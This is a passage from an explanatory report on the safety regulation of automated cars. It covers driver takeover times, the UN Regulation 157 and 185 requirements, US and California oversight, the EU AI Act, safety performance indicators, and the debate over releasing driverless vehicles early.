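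Eriksson and colleagues also report strong correlations between simulator and road times, which they take as support for simulator research. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and any two lists sorted that way will correlate. The result suggests that the two distributions have a similar shape, but it cannot show that people who are slow in a simulator are also slow on the road, because the two groups were different people.

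Other features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be in ordinary use. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and practice makes drivers about a second faster. An owner may get the first urgent alert after months of uneventful trips, when attention has declined as the previous section described. Google reported that its professional test drivers responded in an average of 0.84 seconds over 272 events on public roads, but their job was to watch for failures.

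Simulator experiments are therefore better evidence for comparisons, such as the effect of holding a phone, than for exact times. They are still necessary, because it would be irresponsible to put a distracted volunteer at risk of a real crash at 120 km/h.

### What the UN rule requires

The ten-second minimum comes from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and do all the driving. These systems may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

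A takeover under the regulation goes like this:

1. The car requests a takeover as soon as it detects something it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings. If it knows about the problem in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before getting there.
2. It goes on driving while it waits, and turns off any film or game on its own displays.
3. After four seconds at most, it makes the request more insistent.
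4. If the driver still has not taken over, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.
5. It then stays put until somebody drives it away.

For a problem that the car knows about in advance, a car that holds its speed *v* for the full ten seconds must make the request at least

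10*v* + *v*²/8

metres beforehand. This is about 200 metres at 60 km/h, 410 metres at 30 m/s and 520 metres at 130 km/h. A car that slows down while it waits needs less.

Ten seconds is too long to wait when a hazard appears suddenly, so the regulation has a separate rule for emergencies. If the car cannot avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 m/s², it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre at once, braking fully if necessary. At 30 m/s, stopping at 5 m/s² takes 90 metres. A driver with the average takeover time would travel 81 metres before touching the controls, so the car must handle such hazards itself.

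The crash in the 2013 experiment would not have counted as an emergency. To stop in time, the car would have had to brake at 3.3 m/s² with five seconds' warning, or 2.4 m/s² with seven. Since the UN regulation requires a car to avoid any collision it safely can, an approved car would have had to stop without the driver's help. The experiment is still relevant because drivers may intervene anyway. With some exceptions, steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel switches the system off, and the driver may then swerve into an occupied lane that the car would have stayed out of.

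The ten-second minimum does not apply to a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes. The car may begin to stop immediately, and the regulation accepts that the car may no longer meet the other requirements. The driver may then be badly needed but has no guaranteed time to respond. The regulation also offers little protection against a hazard that the car fails to detect, because the car then neither brakes nor requests a takeover.

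Slow driver responses still matter when the car can stop by itself, because a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous. If 100,000 cars each requested one takeover a day, about 28 would begin to stop each day under one of the two invented distributions above, and about 670 under the other, because the driver had not responded within ten seconds.

### Monitoring the driver

One way to reduce that number is to check whether the driver is able to respond before a takeover is needed. The UN regulation requires the car to request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. The car must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it gives a warning and then requests a takeover within 15 seconds.

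A driver who falls asleep just after passing this check could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop: 30 until the warning, 15 until the request and 10 after that. At 30 m/s the car would cover 1,650 metres. This delay is acceptable only because the car is still driving and can brake for sudden hazards. The check is useful because the car usually detects a sleeping driver on a quiet stretch of road, where a slow response does little harm.

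The check establishes that the driver is awake and in position, but not that they are paying attention, since somebody absorbed in a novel also blinks and moves their head. The car can turn off its own screen but can't make the driver put down a book or phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend prohibiting handheld activities wherever a takeover may be urgent, and suggest that a mounted display could be safer.

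Monitoring can also change how drivers behave. When Merat and colleagues made the car hand over control to drivers who looked away, about half had learned by the third time to keep their eyes towards the road. But their gaze and steering were less steady after these handovers than after scheduled ones. The system handed over control just when it had detected that they were inattentive. The UN regulation handles this better, since the car warns the driver first and keeps driving.

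### The cars on sale

Few drivers have been covered by the ten-second rule. In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS offered Level 3 in Germany, at up to 60 km/h for BMW and 95 km/h for Mercedes. Both makers were dropping it from their revised models. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes this to expensive technology and the few situations in which drivers could use it. The Mercedes system, Drive Pilot, had been the only certified Level 3 system available to American drivers, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is developing a new Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, the maximum in the UN regulation.

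China granted its first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025 and was preparing a second batch in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Volkswagen is testing on public roads in Hefei and aims to have its technology ready by 2027. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD has also begun road tests. These are test permits, so they do not mean that the cars are on sale.

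Mercedes is introducing hands-free Level 2 driving in Germany and the United States. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that it works at up to 130 km/h on motorways and that drivers must always be ready to take over. Regulation 157 and its ten-second minimum do not apply to Level 2. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, Level 2 drivers take over about half a second faster than Level 3 drivers, presumably because they are supposed to be watching the road. At 130 km/h, the car travels 36 metres in each second that a driver who has stopped watching takes to look up.

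## What the rules demand before and after release

An official can check the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 with a stopwatch. The UN's newer regulation on automated driving sets few such numbers because it covers everything from Level 3 cars to driverless taxis, and no list of tests could include every situation these vehicles may meet. Instead, the manufacturer must submit an argument to officials before sale that the vehicle is safe, then report on its performance afterwards. American federal law leaves most of the checking until after release.

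### The UN regulation and its legal status

WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, adopted the new rules on 24 June 2026 in two versions that share a technical core. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. The first is a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty, and it binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and those of the EU, which recognise one another's approvals. The second is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

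GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records both votes, but the binding version was not yet in force in December 2026. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent governments the text as "draft" Regulation 185. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it could take effect about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a guidance document meant to explain what evidence will satisfy the requirements is due to be considered for adoption in March 2027. The drafting group also plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029.

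Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main duties, as they stood in the draft of the template:

1. The manufacturer runs a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities that covers the vehicle from development to operation. Internal and external auditors examine it periodically.
2. It defines the vehicle's operating domain.
3. It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows how far the simulator's results can be trusted.
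4. It submits a safety case. Officials review this and may demand more tests.
5. After release, it monitors the vehicles, investigates and reports safety-relevant events, and uses what it learns to revise its list of hazards.

The vehicle must record data about its driving so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

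*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* (2025) shows how a safety case can handle both specific and general requirements. For a specific requirement, such as following distance, engineers run many scenarios, compare the distance in each with the permitted distance, and record a pass or a fail. For a general requirement, the regulation supplies no such measure, so the manufacturer has to show how the vehicle responds in the relevant scenarios and argue, with figures, that the response is good enough.

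### Can officials judge the argument?

The most general requirement is that the system drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supported adopting the template but objected that nobody has defined this driver in measurable terms. It prefers a standard of "absence of unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure. With the human comparison, a reviewer can at least ask specific questions, such as how fast a careful driver would have passed the school in Santa Monica.

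The Alliance has a stronger complaint about the number of tests. A manufacturer must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the template does not specify how many scenarios are enough. The Alliance calls the result an "infinite test space". The calculations in the second section support this complaint, since no practical number of ordinary miles would establish the rate of a very rare hazard. Officials will have to use other criteria to decide when to stop testing, such as whether new scenarios still reveal new faults.

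The Alliance also says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the template envisages. The Alliance has an interest in avoiding review before sale, but its objection deserves an answer, particularly for the binding version. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a weak review in one country could allow a car onto the roads of dozens of others.

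One requirement, which directly addresses what went wrong in the 2023 Cruise crash, is that the vehicle must remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance replies that these agents may be slow to arrive in many parts of the United States. A car could then block a rural road for an hour, but a narrow exception could let it move once somebody had confirmed that nobody was underneath it.

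Governments are working on gaps in the text, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested considering requirements for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive, the problem that stranded Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group want the car to give up control gradually when a driver takes over, and to take it back if the driver is not controlling the car safely, which would help when drivers grab the wheel before they understand the situation. Japan raised the difficulty of systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, since investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a car using one crashed.

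### Recalls and permits in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The law requires these standards to be objective, and as Sidley notes, none yet covers automated driving. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it cannot adopt the text need only explain why in writing. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027 on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, remote assistance and road works.

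Federal oversight therefore depends mainly on finding defects in vehicles already on the road. NHTSA treats automated driving software as motor vehicle equipment, so a company must recall software with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. The crash-reporting order described in the first section helps the agency find such defects, but its latest version is narrower than earlier ones. For instance, according to the Federal Register, companies must now report less severe crashes of automated vehicles only if the property damage reaches a threshold.

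A reporting system based on crashes misses dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as Waymo's school bus violations. The UN rules also require manufacturers to report performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk. The Alliance would like the template's reporting thresholds to match those in the American order. It points out that "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. That is a fair objection to one threshold, but it doesn't justify leaving out events without a crash.

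California adds a check before release. A company needs permits from the state DMV to test with a person at the wheel, to test without one, and to offer driverless cars to the public, plus a separate permit from the utilities regulator to carry paying passengers. The DMV can restrict or suspend its permits, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the state a record of violations that cause no crash.

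| | Before release | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Officials audit safety management and review the safety case and tests | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports crashes and other serious problems |
| US federal law | The manufacturer certifies compliance with general vehicle standards | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |
| California | The company obtains permits for testing, public use and passenger service | The state restricts or suspends permits, and police issue notices |

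State and federal powers complement each other. California can take cars off its own freeways in a day, while a federal recall may take months but covers the whole country. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. Unless it gave NHTSA a comparable power to stop a fleet quickly, the public could lose the protection of fast state action.

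### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU approves driverless vehicles under its 2022 regulation, but a manufacturer may register at most 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit, first for cars that park themselves. The Commission set a stricter rule for these cars than the one for the pedestrian behind the van. They must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in their path, including anyone who steps out from behind an obstruction.

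Such a rule is realistic only because the car is slow. It may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower limit if the car park requires one. Under the Commission's braking assumptions, a car at 10 km/h needs about 1.3 metres to stop. The manufacturer also declares the smallest person the car can detect, and the testers use an object of that size. Testers should check the declaration as carefully as the braking, because a car could pass every test with an object larger than a toddler.

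The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has two articles that seem relevant here. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a plan written in advance.

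The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The Act leaves cars and unmanned aircraft to their own sectoral laws, so Articles 14 and 72 do not apply to them directly. When the Commission writes new vehicle or aviation rules about AI that performs a safety function, it must take into account some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 72.

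This arrangement is sensible for human oversight, because a stop button would not have saved Elaine Herzberg and vehicle rules can specify how much time a person needs. But it means any duty to monitor driverless cars after sale has to come from vehicle law.

### When field data contradict the safety case

Companies that monitor their vehicles collect far more data than anyone can read, and must decide in advance which results would show that something is wrong. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, offers a method. Koopman, who led the drafting, describes it in *UL 4600: What to Include in an Autonomous Vehicle Safety Case*. The standard lists what a safety case must address and has the company attach safety performance indicators to its claims, but it sets no required crash rate.

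A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The company must then repair the vehicle, or correct the argument and show that the vehicle is still safe enough without relying on that claim. This link to a claim distinguishes the indicator from an ordinary statistic, such as how often a car brakes hard.

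An invented indicator for school buses might work like this:

1. **Claim.** The car wrongly passes a stopped school bus in no more than one encounter in 10,000.
2. **Measurement.** Reviewers outside the software team count the encounters and violations in the cars' recordings, and add violations caught by the buses' own cameras, because a car that fails to see a bus's signals will not record a violation.
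3. **Threshold.** The fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week, or 8,000 in four weeks. If the claim is true, the expected number of violations in four weeks is 0.8, and the chance of four or more is about 1%. The company sets the threshold at four.
4. **Response.** On the fourth violation, the company treats the claim as false. It keeps its cars away from school bus stops at school times that same day, looks for the cause, and lifts the restriction only after it has tested a repair and revised the safety case.

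If a software update raised the true rate to one in 1,000, the cars would commit two violations a week, and the fourth would come after about two weeks on average. A threshold of three would be reached three or four days sooner. But over a school year of nine four-week periods, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 35%, compared with 8% for a threshold of four. A company that wants to react faster can also attach indicators to the supporting claims, such as the share of school-bus questions that remote assistants answer wrongly. The wrong answer in Austin in January 2026 would have counted toward that indicator even if the car had rejected it.

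Indicators based on near misses could give earlier warning than crashes. A European Commission paper, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, tested some of these indicators on recordings of ordinary driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was compared with a stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead correctly ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. Most individual warnings would still be false, but a sudden rise in their weekly number could reveal a fault in a new release.

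It is less clear whether a manufacturer would have to report such a rise. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed change to the guidance on which performance problems count as unreasonable risks. The change would delete references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding overall thresholds for exposure to hazards. If governments accept it, a company might handle some breached indicators internally without reporting them.

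American companies have another reason to be cautious about what they write down. The Alliance warns that lawyers could use safety-case documents against manufacturers in court. A company that fears this may make vague claims or set loose thresholds, so officials should examine both before the data arrive.

### Keeping the argument up to date

Denney, Pai and Habli, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), proposed a repeating cycle for revising a safety case. Engineers identify the most uncertain claims, monitor data that bear on them, analyse how the data affect confidence in the argument, and respond by changing the system or the argument. The underwater vehicle's confidence monitors and the school-bus indicator could supply data for such a cycle. Software can recalculate a figure automatically, but it cannot detect that the argument lacks a claim about flooded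 roads, so engineers still have to look for incidents that do not fit anywhere in the argument.

Frequent software updates make the work harder. If Waymo released a new version every week, cars running each version would encounter only 2,000 buses in the invented example, too few to establish a rate of one in 10,000. Pooling data from several versions would give a larger sample but could hide a fault in the latest one. The company would need to analyze the versions both separately and together, and repeat its staged school-bus tests before every release.

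Officials cannot review a complete safety case every week either. In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a proposal to regulate how manufacturers manage AI, including their data, testing and changes, so that they would not need a new approval for each model update. Skipping approval seems unavoidable for routine updates, but the update behind Waymo's school bus fault might well have looked routine. Officials could require a fixed set of whole-car tests for every release and reserve a full review for changes that affect the safety case's main claims.

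### Does waiting cost lives?

Meeting these requirements takes time, and people die on the roads in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND, 2017) compares releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across 500 possible futures that vary in how quickly the cars improve and how quickly people adopt them. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term, in some cases by more than half a million.

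A simplified calculation shows where numbers of that size can come from. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and automated cars' share of the driving rises steadily from zero to 10% over ten years. If the cars are 10% safer throughout, they save about 2,000 lives. Now suppose that, because of early release, automated cars also reach the point where they do half of all driving and are 80% safer two years sooner. At that stage they would save 16,000 lives a year, so reaching it two years sooner would save 32,000. Nearly all of the benefit comes from faster improvement and adoption, rather than from the first cars.

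Koopman and others object that the early benefit is assumed. If the first cars are 10% more dangerous, the 2,000 lives saved become 2,000 lost. By the method in Kalra's earlier work with Paddock, demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take roughly 50 billion miles, so nobody could use test driving to apply a rule that releases cars once they are 10% safer. Early release could also delay the later benefit. Cruise stopped its entire driverless fleet after one crash, and if a loss of public trust delayed automated driving by two years, the same 32,000 lives would be lost.

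The other objection concerns who bears the risk. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, have not agreed to the risk from a driverless taxi. They have not agreed to the risk from newly licensed teenagers either, and the public accepts that, but a fault in a driverless car can be repeated across a fleet of 3,000. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a better average is not enough if the cars drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet that halved deaths among car occupants but killed more children near schools would be hard to defend, even if total deaths fell.

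Waymo's record has strengthened the case for early release since 2017. Its reduction in injury crashes far exceeds the 10% that Kalra and Groves considered, although its effect on deaths is still unsettled. Supporters would still need to show that driverless service improves the cars faster than testing with a person at the wheel does. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes suggests that experience does not always lead to a lasting fix.

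Those who want stricter checks need figures for particular groups, such as injuries to pedestrians per mile driven near schools, and evidence that the checks would prevent those injuries. They also need to show how much delay the checks cause. Testing whether a car stays stopped when a dummy is lying in front of it might take a few weeks, whereas some of Kalra and Groves's scenarios involve decades of waiting. On the invented figures above, a month's delay leads to very few additional deaths if engineers keep improving the cars meanwhile, but about 1,300 if it also delays the mature technology by a month.
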